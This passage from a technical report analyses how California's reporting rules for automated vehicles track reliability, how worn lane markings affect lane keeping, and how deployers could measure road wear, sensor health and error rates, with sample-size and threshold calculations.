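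To separate them, an analyst needs to compare different roads under the same software. Suppose a company drives on two groups of similar roads, each with 0.20 disengagements per 1,000 miles in the first year. The road agency then repaints only one group. In the second year, after several software updates, the rate is 0.12 on the repainted roads and 0.16 on the others. The fleet appears more reliable because the overall rate has fallen, but the rate is a third higher on the roads without new paint, which suggests that wear offset part of the software's improvement.

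To make this comparison, the company would need the software version, road section and mileage for each group, as well as the dates of repainting. It would have to drive about 1.4 million miles in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.12 and 0.16, and about twice as far if its counts varied as much as Waymo's. The comparison could still be misleading if the updates helped more on fresh paint than on worn paint.

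A company could get an answer sooner by running an old version of its software on new camera images from the same route and checking the output against labels. Since that version has not changed, any loss of accuracy must come from changes in the images or in the correct answers. Outsiders can't run this test because they have neither the software nor the images.

The old records identified each car and its monthly mileage, which allowed one check on ageing sensors. An analyst could compare older and newer cars from the same company in the same month, when they probably ran similar software on similar roads. If disengagements rose with a car's age, sensor wear would be a plausible cause. Hong and colleagues tested for general differences between cars but not for age. Their data also lacked vehicle models, speeds, and whether a car was on a busy street or a motorway. Pan and colleagues recommend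 linking each event to its exposure, software version, severity and repair, which would make such comparisons more reliable.

### What replaced the disengagement reports

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Its announcement, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), calls them the most comprehensive in the nation. The rules also give manufacturers other duties, but these four kinds of report are the most relevant to tracking reliability.

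| Report | What triggers it | Permits covered |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
| Immobilisation | A driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on site or remotely | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | On roads with a limit of at least 35 mph, the vehicle slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second | Testing only |
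| Mileage | Each month of driving | Testing and deployment |

System failure reports must give the date, the time, and coordinates to four decimal places, which locate the event to within about ten metres. Companies must also describe the underlying cause using set categories, including hardware, software, weather, construction, and "road surface or traffic conditions". They had 120 days from the rules' effective date to start reporting. If that period began on 28 April, it ended on 26 August.

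According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department dropped disengagement reports because they had not provided meaningful safety insights. Disengagements included voluntary and routine takeovers, so a high count did not necessarily mean that a system had failed. Industry commenters argued that disengagements were the available measure least directly connected with safety. They proposed reporting system failures instead, to avoid the burden of reporting harmless events, and the department accepted their argument.

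There are good reasons not to rely on disengagements. Pan and colleagues point out that the measure misses dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over, and the federal study shows how much it depended on drivers' caution and companies' wording.

The case for keeping the old reports is that precautionary takeovers can be an early sign of decline. A driver may take over because the car is drifting towards the edge of a worn lane, long before any component malfunctions. One takeover means little, but a steady rise on the same roads would suggest decline. The old reports also let outsiders notice changes such as the tripling of Nuro's rate. The DMV could have answered the objection about harmless events by keeping precautionary takeovers in the reports and requiring companies to label them.

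### Will outsiders see slow decline more easily?

Slow decline will probably be harder to see in tests with a human driver, at least for the first few years, because the new reports leave out precautionary takeovers and so should contain fewer events. If only one in seven disengagements still had to be reported, roughly the share that the automated system itself initiated in 2022 and 2023, the margin of error on a trend would be about 2.6 times as wide.

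The change also breaks the data series. The last published disengagement data end in November 2025, before the new reports begin, so analysts may have no overlapping period in which to compare the two measures. Researchers will have no consistent baseline for judging whether a company's cars have become less reliable since 2024.

Companies also have to decide what counts as a failure. According to the California State Assembly, the definition includes cases where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited". A camera that misses a faded line could count, but a company could also argue that nothing malfunctioned because the software worked as designed. If companies interpret the definition differently, or change their interpretations over time, the new figures will have the same problem as the old ones.

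The new rules help outsiders locate failures. If system failures repeatedly occur within a few metres of each other, an outsider can inspect the road and ask the road agency when it last repainted the lines. To calculate a failure rate, though, the outsider would also need the miles driven on that road. The California DMV describes mileage totals for each type of permit, not for each road, so a cluster of failures could just reflect more driving there.

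Hard-braking reports are the most promising source for tests, because they use a numerical threshold and don't depend on a driver's or company's judgement. A rise in braking for objects that aren't there could reveal ageing sensors. The reports would be less useful for detecting worn lane markings, since a car that drifts out of its lane may not brake.

The old rules required no disengagement reports from commercial driverless services, so any reporting is an improvement. The public can now compare the number of immobilisations with the miles driven each month. But a robotaxi can get gradually worse at keeping its lane without ever getting stuck, so the decline might not show up in the new reports until it causes a crash.

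## Do automated vehicles hand back control more often on poorly kept roads?

Cars that steer by reading lane lines probably hand back control more often on poorly kept roads, but no field study has shown that wear is the cause. Faded and low-contrast markings are common where lane keeping fails in production cars. The studies that found this judged the markings from video instead of measuring them, and none compared failures per mile on the same road before and after repainting. The answer also depends on the vehicle, since a van that follows a detailed map can drive on roads with no markings.

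### Where test vehicles ran into trouble

In August 2022, engineers drove two research cars 1,086 miles around Minnesota to find roads that would cause problems for driver-assistance systems (Tillman, Weber and Hudson, 2022, *Drive MN Final Report*). Humans drove the whole way with all assistance off, because the onboard computers couldn't run the automation and record data at the same time. The team then ran video from one car, a Ford Fusion, through two open-source lane-detection programs and reviewed the results by eye. They noted more than 300 places and grouped the problems into ramps and turn lanes, worn or hidden lane lines, roadworks and repairs, poor contrast, tight curves, fog and harsh shadows, and places where the markings lead to two different roadways.

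On one road with a poor centre line, the software mistook the far edge of the oncoming lane for the edge of its own lane. A car that centred itself between those lines would move into oncoming traffic. The software also mistook sealed cracks and tyre marks for lane lines. The four most common problems were worn lines, ramps, roadworks and poor contrast. But the 300 places include examples of good detection, and Tillman and colleagues caution that the counts don't indicate how often each problem occurs on the roads. The automation never ran during the drive, so there were no disengagements to record, only detection errors that might cause one.

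A project in Ohio counted real disengagements but did not measure road condition. The *Ohio Rural Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Project Final Evaluation Report* (2024) covers three vans running Apollo, an open-source automated driving program, which travelled 3,822 miles on three routes near Athens from mid-2023 to February 2024. They drove 2,611 of those miles in automated mode and disengaged 726 times, or about once every 3.6 automated miles. The project mapped the locations, and students at Youngstown State University reviewed 502 of the disengagements, of which 29% happened at intersections and 20% in a town centre. Disengagements attributed to lost satellite or phone signals, which the vans needed to find their position, were also common. None of the students' categories covered worn markings or pavement, and the students drew no conclusions about cause and effect.

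Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, tested a Volkswagen van running Autoware, another open-source program. The van was a Level 4 prototype, intended to eventually drive itself within set conditions without a human ready to take over. It covered 236 km (147 miles) in 26 rides over four days in September 2025, all on one 9.9 km route, with a safety driver on board. An expert reviewed recordings of all 30 disengagements and attributed 12 to perception, eight to planning, three to hardware and one to localisation. The other six were unnecessary takeovers by a cautious driver. The perception failures involved traffic lights and objects such as other vehicles, and none of the categories covered road wear. Four days was also too short for the road paint to fade, so the test could not have shown an effect of wear over time.

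An automated shuttle van in the University of Iowa's ADS for Rural America project followed a high-definition map and needed no lane lines. In ten drives in Iowa in October 2022, it stayed in automated mode for 99% of the miles on an unmarked paved road and 99% on a gravel road (Carney, 2024, *Phase 4 (Unmarked Roads) Evaluation Report*). The one takeover on the paved road happened when a tractor with a wide load approached a narrow bridge. Faded paint should make little difference to a van like this, but its reliability depends on how well the map matches the road.

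Other sources address road condition only indirectly. *Prediction of Daily Disengagements of Automated Vehicles Using Explainable Machine Learning Approach* (2024) trained a model on California data and found that the day of the week and the miles travelled contributed most to its overall predictions. None of the predictors it highlights describes the state of the road. For motorways the strongest predictor was the year, which could reflect newer software, different companies or older paint. The US Department of Transportation's *Perform Frequent Infrastructure Maintenance* (2022) summarises a survey of 20 people in the industry, who said that worn lines can lead a vehicle onto the wrong path. This is opinion, though it fits the Minnesota videos. *Highway Readiness Assessment for SAE Levels of Automation and V2X Notification* (2026) calculates that worn markings make a road much less ready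 for automation, but its researchers simulated the wear and chose its weight, so the result depends largely on their assumptions.

### Worn markings and production lane keeping

Wang and colleagues' analysis of production cars provides the most direct evidence on cars that detect lane lines. They used a vision-language model, which can describe images in words, to label the condition of the markings from video. They then trained models to predict from the road and weather whether a car would stay centred, stray or switch off its lane keeping. Curvature and lane markings mattered most to the predictions, followed by weather and lighting. Faded markings were especially harmful when combined with poor light, bad weather or complicated road layouts.

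Wang and colleagues compared the failures with a similar-sized sample of normal driving. This comparison can show that worn markings are more common among failures, but not how many failures occur per mile on roads with worn or fresh markings. A driver needs the rate per mile to judge how large the risk is on a worn road.

Yang and colleagues, using clips from the same collection, show how much other conditions matter. Their separate camera system had low confidence in 13% of the seconds on faded markings and 8% of those on clear markings, so the odds were about 1.7 times as high on faded markings. After they adjusted for speed, curvature, lighting, traffic and other conditions, the odds ratio fell to 1.31, with a 95% range of 0.79 to 2.19, so the remaining difference could be chance.

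This comparison may understate the effect of fading. The clips come from the part of the collection that contains lane-keeping problems, so a road with clear markings tends to appear only if something else, such as a sharp bend, caused a problem there. An ordinary sample would include many uneventful miles on clear markings and might show a wider gap between clear and faded lines.

### Lane keeping that fails without warning

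If a car loses the lane without warning and the driver doesn't react, the failure isn't counted as a disengagement. Yang and colleagues studied such cases by looking for seconds when the dashboard showed the lane as detected but the separate system had low confidence. Carmakers differed both in how often their dashboards showed a lost lane and in how this changed on faded paint.

| Make | Dashboard shows "not detected", clear markings | Same, faded markings | Share of hard-to-detect seconds reported | Low-confidence stretches with no warning |
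|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota and Lexus | 31% | 21% | 46% | 50% |
| Hyundai | 14% | 23% | 44% | 54% |
| Honda | 5% | 9% | 79% | 10% |

Toyota dashboards lost the lane about as often on faded markings as on clear ones but seemed to recover faster, so they spent less time showing "not detected". Anyone relying on them would conclude that faded paint helps Toyotas. Hyundai's typical outage lasted 14 seconds on faded markings and five on clear ones, a difference that would not show up in a simple count of outages. Honda's better results come from 74 minutes of driving in a single model, and the makes were driven on different routes, so the table doesn't rank them fairly. It does suggest that more complete warnings are possible.

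Across all makes, the dashboard gave no warning of low confidence for 216 seconds in every hour of driving. In 78% of those seconds the driver was already steering, mostly through sharp turns at low speed. The other 48 seconds are the dangerous ones because the car was steering itself. About two thirds of them occurred on straight roads. In 46% of these cases the car's position in the lane shifted by more than 50 cm within three seconds, compared with 6% when both systems detected the lane.

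Some of that movement may be measurement error, because the lane position comes from the same camera system whose low confidence defines the silent seconds, and its readings are noisier at those times. But Yang and colleagues point out that the difference was just as large in daylight and on clear markings, where the readings should be most reliable.

These results link silent failure to road condition only loosely. Roads with low-contrast markings made up 18% of all driving but 31% of the seconds when no driver was steering and the car gave no warning. But once a silent failure had begun, the extra sideways movement was about as large on clear markings as on faded ones. Poor markings may therefore make silent failures more frequent without making each one worse.

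Drivers' corrections are a poor substitute for a warning. Hard steering followed 27% of the silent seconds and 6% of the seconds in which both systems detected the lane, but the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for the steering that the road ahead required. The higher rate is therefore not good evidence that drivers noticed the problem, and a study that counted hard steering as lane-keeping failure would mostly be counting normal steering through bends.

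### What else could explain takeovers on worn roads

Heavy traffic wears paint and also gives drivers more reasons to take over. In Ohio, takeovers clustered in town, where there were more vehicles and pedestrians. If the paint there was also more worn, disengagements would be more common where paint was worn even if the vans did not use the lines. Bends could have a similar effect, because tyres cross the lines more often there and lane keeping works less well on curves anyway. Snow and rain can also hide the lines during the same winter that ploughs wear them down.

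Road type can even reverse the apparent effect of a condition such as speed. Wang and colleagues found that lane keeping became less reliable above about 61 mph, but the separate system in Yang and colleagues' data was much less likely to lose confidence at higher speeds. This is probably because fast roads are usually straighter and better marked, which helps detection, while speed itself leaves less time to steer.

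Software changes can affect takeovers more than changes in the road do. In the first phase of the Iowa project, in November 2021, the van drove only the short, straight sections of the unmarked paved road in automated mode. Engineers then added lower speed limits to its map before the curves and a blind hill. Carney reports that by October 2022 the van drove 99% of the road in automated mode, although the road still had no lane markings. Comparing takeovers in the two years without accounting for the map change would wrongly suggest that the road had improved.

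Operators also choose where to use automation. In the Ohio project, humans drove 1,210 of the 3,822 miles, partly because the crews took over in difficult areas. Miles driven by hand can't produce a disengagement, so a rate per total mile would make a bad road look better than it is. The averaging method also affects the rate. The Ohio Rural ADS Project gives an average of 0.816 disengagements per mile for runs that had any, about three times the overall rate per automated mile, probably because this average counts a very short run as heavily as a long one.

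Test drivers and vehicles change over time as well. The Ohio drivers said they needed about 40 hours to feel comfortable with the system, so early runs may include more precautionary takeovers. One of the vans had a steering fault for several months. If such a van drives mostly on one route, the fault can look like a problem with that route.

Controlled tests show that worn road lines can be harder for cameras to detect. But no study has tested whether wear makes takeovers more frequent when traffic, curves, weather, software and drivers are held constant.

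### A study that would answer the question

Researchers could test this link by dividing a fleet's roads into short segments and following each one through repainting. A segment might be half a mile long, with the same pavement and no major junction inside it. For every segment and month, they would need the miles driven in automated mode under each software version, the number of lane-keeping failures, and a dated measurement of the markings and pavement. They could then fit this model:

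*N*ᵢₜᵥ ~ Poisson(*x*ᵢₜᵥ × *λ*ᵢₜᵥ)

ln *λ*ᵢₜᵥ = *α*ᵢ + *γ*ᵥ + *δ*ₜ + *βW*ᵢₜ + *θP*ᵢₜ + *κZ*ᵢₜᵥ

Here *N*ᵢₜᵥ is the number of failures on segment *i* in month *t* under software version *v*, *x*ᵢₜᵥ is the automated mileage, and *λ*ᵢₜᵥ is the failure rate. The term *α*ᵢ accounts for each segment's curves and other fixed features, while *γ*ᵥ and *δ*ₜ account for the software version and the month. *W*ᵢₜ is the wear of the markings, *P*ᵢₜ is the condition of the pavement, such as the length of sealed cracks, and *Z*ᵢₜᵥ is the share of miles driven in rain, in darkness or in heavy traffic. The coefficient *β* measures how the failure rate changes with marking wear. If one unit of *W* is a loss of 50 in retroreflectivity, each such loss multiplies the failure rate by exp(*β*).

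Because each segment has its own level, the model learns about wear only from changes within a segment. Repainting provides a large change on a known date. Suppose a road agency repaints some of the roads and the fleet updates its software at the same time (the numbers are invented):

| Roads | Period | Automated miles | Failures | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repainted | Before | 2,000 | 40 | 20 |
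| Repainted | After | 3,000 | 30 | 10 |
| Not repainted | Before | 2,000 | 24 | 12 |
| Not repainted | After | 3,000 | 27 | 9 |

Repainting cut failures by a third. Failures per 1,000 miles fell from 12 to 9 on the roads without new paint, probably because of the software, and from 20 to 10 on the repainted roads. The model compares the two changes: (10/20) / (9/12) = 0.67. Looking only at the repainted roads would credit the paint with the whole drop from 20 to 10. Comparing the two groups only after the repainting would make fresh paint look slightly worse, since the repainted roads had more failures to begin with, perhaps because they have more bends. If repainting raised retroreflectivity from 100 to 300 while the other roads stayed about the same, *β* is ln(1.5)/4, or 0.10, and each loss of 50 raises the failure rate by about 11%.

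With so few failures, the 95% range for the effect of repainting runs from a 68% fall to a 38% rise. The fleet would need about 65,000 automated miles in total for an 80% chance of detecting a one-third cut, and about twice that if its counts varied as much as Waymo's did. If the study counted only disengagements, and they were as rare as in Waymo's last California report, it would need about 15 million miles. Lane-keeping failures are therefore a better outcome to count. They should include every case in which the car strays by more than a set distance, even if the dashboard gives no warning and the driver doesn't take over. Yang and colleagues suggest checking the car's location with high-precision positioning and a lane-level map, which would avoid relying on a camera that has trouble detecting the same lines.

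Takeovers would still be worth recording. Seegert and colleagues review the logs and sort takeovers by severity, which separates dangerous failures from unnecessary interventions. In a study of road wear, the reviewers should not know how worn the road was, since this could influence their judgement.

The timing of repainting is also a problem, because agencies tend to repaint the worst roads first, and a road that has just had an unusually bad month will often improve by chance. An agency could avoid this by drawing lots to decide which segments to repaint in spring and which in autumn. The analysis should leave out the weeks of the roadworks. It should also treat resurfaced roads separately, because resurfacing changes the contrast and removes old cracks as well as improving the paint.

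Regular measurements need not be expensive. *Deep Learning-Based Road Lane Quality Assessment from Egocentric Dashcam Video* (2026) provides open data and software for grading lane markings from location-tagged smartphone video, so the fleet could grade each segment whenever it drives past. But the software may misgrade markings in the same glare and rain that interfere with the car's own camera, which would make the link between wear and failure look stronger than it is. A crew with a retroreflectometer should therefore check a sample of segments on fixed dates.

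A van that follows a map could serve as a comparison on the same segments. If its failure rate also fell after repainting, something other than the paint, such as lighter traffic, would be responsible. The Iowa project has made its driving data public. Researchers could use the data to practise matching events to road segments, but not to estimate *β* for cars that read the lines.

The effect of wear may also differ between conditions and software versions. The detection tests suggest that *β* is larger on wet nights, and estimating *β* separately for each version would show whether newer software tolerates more wear. Estimating each extra *β* precisely requires more failures, so a small fleet would do better to run the same software version on all its cars until the repainting is complete.

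## What should a deployer measure, how often, and what should trigger action?

A deployer should measure the condition of the surroundings, the health of the sensors, drift in the incoming data, and the error rate on a regular sample of labelled cases. Inspecting the example lane line about every five months gives two readings between the warning level and failure. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 labelled cases per period. The deployer should also set a threshold and a response for each measurement before any alarm goes off.

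### Four layers of monitoring

| Layer | What to measure | What it catches that the others miss |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Retroreflectivity, contrast, roadworks schedules | Wear that has not yet caused errors, and wear on roads where drivers switch the system off |
| Sensors | Sharpness and brightness of a fixed target, camera angle | A fault in one car that the fleet's average hides |
| Data | Line contrast, model confidence, mix of routes and weather | Changes that nobody thought to measure, such as new street lamps |
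| Labelled checks | Error rate on a random sample | Wrong answers when the inputs look normal, as after a road agency moves a lane |

Sensors are easy to neglect because a camera that still produces images seems to work. *Quantitative Measurement of Pavement Distress based on Vehicle Camera and Perspective Correction* (2026) describes a method for measuring cracks and other road damage with a car's front camera. The method works out the camera's perspective once per vehicle and assumes the camera never moves afterwards, so a knock that tilts the camera would distort every later measurement. Because the method takes its scale from standard road markings, engineers could catch the fault by periodically remeasuring a marking of known size.

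Fixed controls help the deployer identify which layer has changed. Engineers can run the same labelled images through the software after every update. Pan and colleagues include errors on such "sentinel" cases among their warning signals. Each car can also photograph the same printed target under the same lamp whenever it returns to the depot. For the roads, a crew can measure a few reference sites with a handheld instrument. Pike, Satterfield and colleagues (2022) say these sites must carry normal traffic in *Methods for Maintaining Pavement Marking Retroreflectivity*, a guide for US road agencies. A line painted in a maintenance yard would wear too slowly to represent a road.

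| Stored images | Depot target | Reference sites | Likely cause of more errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Same | Same | Software update |
| Same | Worse in one car | Same | That car's camera |
| Same | Same | Worse | Worn paint |
| Same | Same | Same | Moved lanes, or a kind of road that the reference sites don't represent |

Hospitals and factories can use the same controls. A radiology department can scan a test object of known composition, and a plant can expose its gas sensors to a known gas.

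### How often to inspect

The inspection interval depends on how long a marking takes to get from the warning level to the failure level. The example line reaches a warning level of 150 in month 18 and a failure level of 100 in month 29. One reading can be wrong, so an agency should fit two into those 11 months:

interval = 11 / 2 ≈ 5 months

The first reading below 150 then comes between months 18 and 23, and the second between months 23 and 28. In the worst case, this leaves one month to repaint. If crews need three months' notice, the inspection interval has to be (11 − 3)/2 = 4 months. A line that wears a quarter faster falls from 150 to 100 in eight and a half months, so it needs an inspection about every three months. The agency could instead raise the warning level to 180. The example line takes 15 months to fall from 180 to 100, so inspections every six months would still give three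 months' notice, but the agency would have to follow up more lines that are still in good condition.

Yearly inspection is too rare for these levels, since a line can fall from 151 to 96 in a year. Pike and colleagues consider annual inspection typically enough once an agency knows how fast its markings wear. But their guide is written for a minimum of 50 on most roads, and the example line takes 18 months to fall from 100 to 50. The US rule lets agencies leave out roads with fewer than 6,000 vehicles a day, so a deployer that uses quiet roads can't assume anybody measures them.

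At least one inspection should take place after winter. A line would drop from 150 to 105 over five months with ten snowplough clearings, according to Mull's formula for North Carolina.

Without wear curves for car cameras, a deployer can't calculate in advance how often to test them. Photographing a target at the depot takes seconds, so each car can do it daily until the records show how fast the cameras age.

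### How many cases to label

The number of labelled cases depends mostly on the smallest rise in errors that the deployer wants to detect. To compare two periods with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each period needs

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 2% to 3%, *n* is 7.85 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800. At 30 seconds per image, that is 32 hours of work per period. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% requires 1,100 cases, while detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5% requires 13,800.

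The alarm threshold should be lower than the error rate the deployer wants to detect. An alarm set at a measured 3% would miss a true rate of 3% about half the time. With 3,800 cases in each period, a measured rise of about 0.7 percentage points is already statistically significant.

Few researchers have studied how to monitor AI systems with limited labels. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review, lists 45 works that aim to detect declining performance, but only two on this problem. A deployer still has several ways to get more information from the same labels.

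A large test before deployment can roughly halve the number of cases needed in each later period, from about 3,800 to 1,750, if it measures the original error rate almost exactly. The deployer can also label about 290 cases a week and feed them into a CUSUM or an anytime-valid test, so that a large rise in the error rate triggers an alarm before the quarter ends.

When errors are rare, most labels in a random sample confirm that the system was right. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli (2026) sorts cases into groups, labels more of the suspicious ones, and weights the results to undo the oversampling. He reports that this gives more precise estimates than either grouping or oversampling alone. Suppose a tenth of a lane detector's answers have low confidence and 15% of them are wrong, compared with 0.5% of the rest. If about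 a third of the labels go to the low-confidence answers, the deployer needs about half as many labels as random sampling would for the same precision. The saving shrinks if the detector starts making confident mistakes, such as following tar seams, but the estimate stays correct on average as long as every case has a known chance of selection.

A deployer can also adjust the labelling rate according to the evidence of drift. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) tested this on software that recognises connected devices from their network traffic. Labelling 0.1% of the traffic in every period kept the software up to date. Cutting that rate equally in all periods made the software noticeably worse, but cutting it only when the devices' behaviour was changing little worked about as well as keeping the full rate. *The First-Order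 Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) describes related methods, including Drift2Act, which uses evidence of drift to set the size of a label audit.

A deployer should still label some cases where the data look stable, because drift signals can't show that a lane has moved. It should also sample worn roads separately, because only 76 of 3,800 random images would come from the 2% of roads in the worst condition. At a 2% error rate, those 76 images would contain one or two errors, so the deployer wouldn't notice if the rate doubled but would notice a tenfold rise.

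### Measuring road wear from moving vehicles

Handheld instruments are accurate but slow. Pike and colleagues call for at least 16 readings per section, with traffic control to protect the crew. Older vehicle-mounted units measure one line at a time, so they need three passes to cover a two-lane road.

Florida's transport department tested a camera-based unit that measures the retroreflectivity of every line across the lane in one pass. Raj, Senske and Fletcher (2025), in *Machine Vision Approach to Retroreflectivity Measurements*, compared it with handheld instruments at 3,696 spots. Its readings averaged 14 to 34 too low, while those from the department's older mobile unit averaged 77 to 105 too low. Two runs of the new unit over the same section differed by no more than 40 in 95% of comparisons.

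These errors matter most when an agency compares readings over time. Switching from the old unit to the new one would raise readings by roughly 60 to 80 even with no new paint, which could hide about a year of wear on the example line. The agency should therefore drive both units over the same roads before switching. Readings can also differ by 40 between runs, which is more than the line wears between two inspections. The example line falls only from 150 to 124 in five months, so a single pair of readings can't confirm the trend.

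The Florida unit also measured contrast, but the results changed with clouds, glare and shadows during the day. Raj and colleagues concluded that the results gave no basis for action. This gap is serious because daytime detection seems to depend more on contrast than on retroreflectivity.

In a Massachusetts study, Hou and colleagues drove two lidar systems twice over the same road, and each system's two runs agreed almost perfectly (R² close to 0.99). The readings are therefore repeatable, but both runs could share the same error. The readings also correlated well with those of a mobile retroreflectometer, with some outliers that the team attributed to mismatched locations. Rumble strips shifted the cheaper lidar's readings by up to 50 unless the software corrected for them.

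For new paint, the team proposes monthly surveys that flag any stretch of at least 100 feet that reads more than 100 below the road's average. Engineers then check the installation records and inspect the stretch. This rule finds bad batches of paint, but it can't detect even wear across the whole road because the average falls too, so long-term monitoring also needs a fixed limit.

Using existing data can cost even less. *Multi-Source Comprehensive Program to Assess, Monitor, and Report Retroreflectivity of Pavement Markings* (Mohammadi, Medina and Rashidi, 2025) uses lidar scans and street-level images that Utah already collects to predict whether a marking's retroreflectivity is above or below 100. Predictions from images alone were right more than 84% of the time on most highways, and predictions from both sources were right more than 95% of the time on some. Images don't measure how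 much headlight light a marking reflects, so the image-only model relies on visible signs of wear, and Mohammadi and colleagues advise more caution with its results. The study covers mainly durable markings on interstates, so its findings may not apply to ordinary paint.

Ordinary cameras do worse at distinguishing degrees of wear. Antariksa, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Advanced AI-based Object Detection Models*, trained software to grade markings in daytime images from New Jersey. Their preferred version had an average precision, scored from 0 to 1, of 0.82 for good markings, 0.27 for moderate ones and 0.42 for poor ones. The software is therefore least reliable on the markings that an agency most needs to find. They labelled only 865 images, so more labels might help.

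*Deep Learning-Based Road Lane Quality Assessment from Egocentric Dashcam Video*, a Texas study, calculates contrast and continuity directly from smartphone video instead of relying on hand grading. On 50 images, the continuity score had a rank correlation of 0.73 with people's quality rankings. The team recorded all 63,839 frames by day in clear or moderately cloudy weather, so the results provide little evidence of how well the scores would work on wet nights.

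### Lane-keeping systems as surveyors

Cars with lane keeping already assess every lane line they pass. *Prioritizing Roadway Pavement Marking Maintenance Using Lane Keep Assist Sensor Data* proposes using these assessments to decide which Indiana interstates to repaint first. The researchers collected them in 2020 by filming a Subaru's dashboard. In 2021 they read them directly from a Lincoln's internal data network, a method that would be easier to extend to a large fleet.

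The researchers attribute much of the higher detection rate in the second survey to roadworks that had ended; new paint was not the main cause. In one direction of Interstate 94, detection rose from 52.3% to 92.6%, and images suggest that low sun had caused the earlier misses. Road salt caused misses on another interstate in February. Ranking roads from a single drive could therefore lead to repainting sound markings. Several passes at different times of day and in different weather would make the ranking more reliable.

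A similar pilot in Ohio, by Honda and the state's transport department, used car cameras and other sensors to survey more than 3,000 miles of road for potholes, damaged guardrails and faded lane markings, according to the University of Cincinnati's *AI technology could change how potholes are repaired in Ohio* (2026). Roads & Bridges' *Ohio DOT Pilot Uses Real-Time Vehicle Data to Detect Roadway Deficiencies* reports projected savings of more than $4.5 million a year and accuracy of up to 99% for damaged signs. Damaged signs are much easier to recognise than partly worn paint.

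A car's camera can also degrade together with the roads it measures. If *y* is the contrast that car *v* records on road *s*, on a logarithmic scale, then

*y*ₛᵥ = *r*ₛ + *c*ᵥ + error

where *r*ₛ is the road's true contrast and *c*ᵥ the effect of the car's camera. When several cars drive the same road, their readings show which camera is worse than the others. But if every lens in the fleet ages at the same rate, all the readings fall together, exactly as they would if every road had worn. More driving can't separate the two explanations. The deployer needs an outside reference, such as the depot target or a site that a crew measures by hand.

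The Indiana researchers recommend a diverse fleet because sensors differ between cars. Mixing old and new cars would also help reveal ageing. Cars should keep recording when a human drives, so that the worst roads stay in the data.

### Responses and their thresholds

Responses should become stronger as the evidence and the danger increase. Pan and colleagues recommend this for AI agents, with responses ranging from extra logging to pausing the system, requiring human approval and isolating it. The table applies this approach to a lane-keeping system with a normal error rate of 2%. Its thresholds are examples, and a deployer should replace them with thresholds based on results for its own cameras.

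| Response | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | A drift alarm, or one reading below 150 | Measure the road by hand and label extra images from it |
| Restrict | A reading below 150, or below 100 | Below 150, no automated driving there on wet nights; below 100, none at all |
| Repair | Two readings below 150, or a failed depot check | Ask the agency to repaint, or clean or replace the camera |
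| Retrain | Labelled errors above 2.7%, with roads and cameras sound | Train on recent labelled images and test before release |
| Withdraw | Labelled errors above 5%, or above 2.7% for 60 days with no known cause | Switch the system off across the fleet |

The wet-night limit draws on results from the warning system that missed three in ten lines at a reading of 142 in moderately heavy rain. A restriction can take effect the same day, while repainting may take months. The deployer could lift the restriction only after a reading above 200, so that measurement error doesn't switch it on and off.

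Retraining is a poor remedy for worn paint. If the line is too faint for the camera to record, training cannot recover it, and the model may learn to follow kerbs or joints instead. Retraining makes more sense when the images still contain the information the model needs, as when a fleet moves to a district with different markings.

A new model can also be worse than the old one, so the deployer should test both on the same labelled cases. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) points out that one label can be used to judge every candidate model on that input. Suppose the old model is wrong on 60 of 1,000 recent images and the new one on 45. If each model had been tested on a separate sample, the difference could easily be due to chance. When both are tested on the same images, the deployer can look only at those where exactly one model was wrong. Suppose there are 25 of these, with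 the old model wrong on 20 and the new one on five. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 250 times.

Deployers should set these thresholds in advance because staff can usually find a plausible excuse for an alarm, such as a wet month or a new route. They also have a reason to accept the excuse, because restricting a service costs money.

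### Cost and alarm fatigue

A cheap survey produces many false alarms when few roads are badly worn. Suppose 50 of 1,000 road sections are worn (below 100) and an image model is right 84% of the time on both worn and sound sections. It flags 42 of the worn sections and 152 of the sound ones, so only about one flag in five is correct.

The survey can still save money if a crew measures the flagged sections instead of repairing them right away. The crew would measure 194 sections instead of 1,000, though it would miss eight worn ones. Pike and colleagues suggest a similar combination, with inspectors replacing markings that clearly fail, leaving those that are clearly adequate, and measuring only the marginal ones.

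Alarms from different layers should also follow different routes. A high labelled error rate is direct evidence of harm and should immediately reach someone with the authority to restrict the service. Drift alarms can go into a weekly list, ranked by how many miles the fleet drives on each road. If a crew can check ten sites a month, a list of 40 leaves 30 unchecked, so the deployer has to raise the threshold or pay for more checks.

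Requiring two layers to agree before acting reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if the layers were independent. Two independent layers that each gave a false alarm 5% of the time would both do so at once only 0.25% of the time. Real layers can share causes of error. For example, a week of rain can lower both line contrast and model confidence. Agreement between the fleet's cameras and a handheld instrument is stronger evidence because they share fewer sources of error.

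The deployer should also measure how well the monitoring programme works. For AI agents, Pan and colleagues suggest tracking missed severe cases, the burden of false alarms, and the time taken to detect and contain problems. A road fleet could test these by artificially fading the road lines in one district's images without telling the monitoring staff, while leaving the cars' driving software untouched. If nobody investigates within the agreed time, the staff are probably ignoring alarms or the threshold is too high.

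## Who is responsible for watching, and what happens when the duty is split?

Several parties have a legal duty to watch part of the problem, but no current rule on roads requires anyone to combine what they find. Car makers mostly have to monitor for crashes and malfunctions. US road agencies must have a method for keeping lane markings above a minimum visibility level set for human drivers at night. A car that gets worse at following lane markings as they fade can go undetected under both requirements.

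### The Mountain View crash

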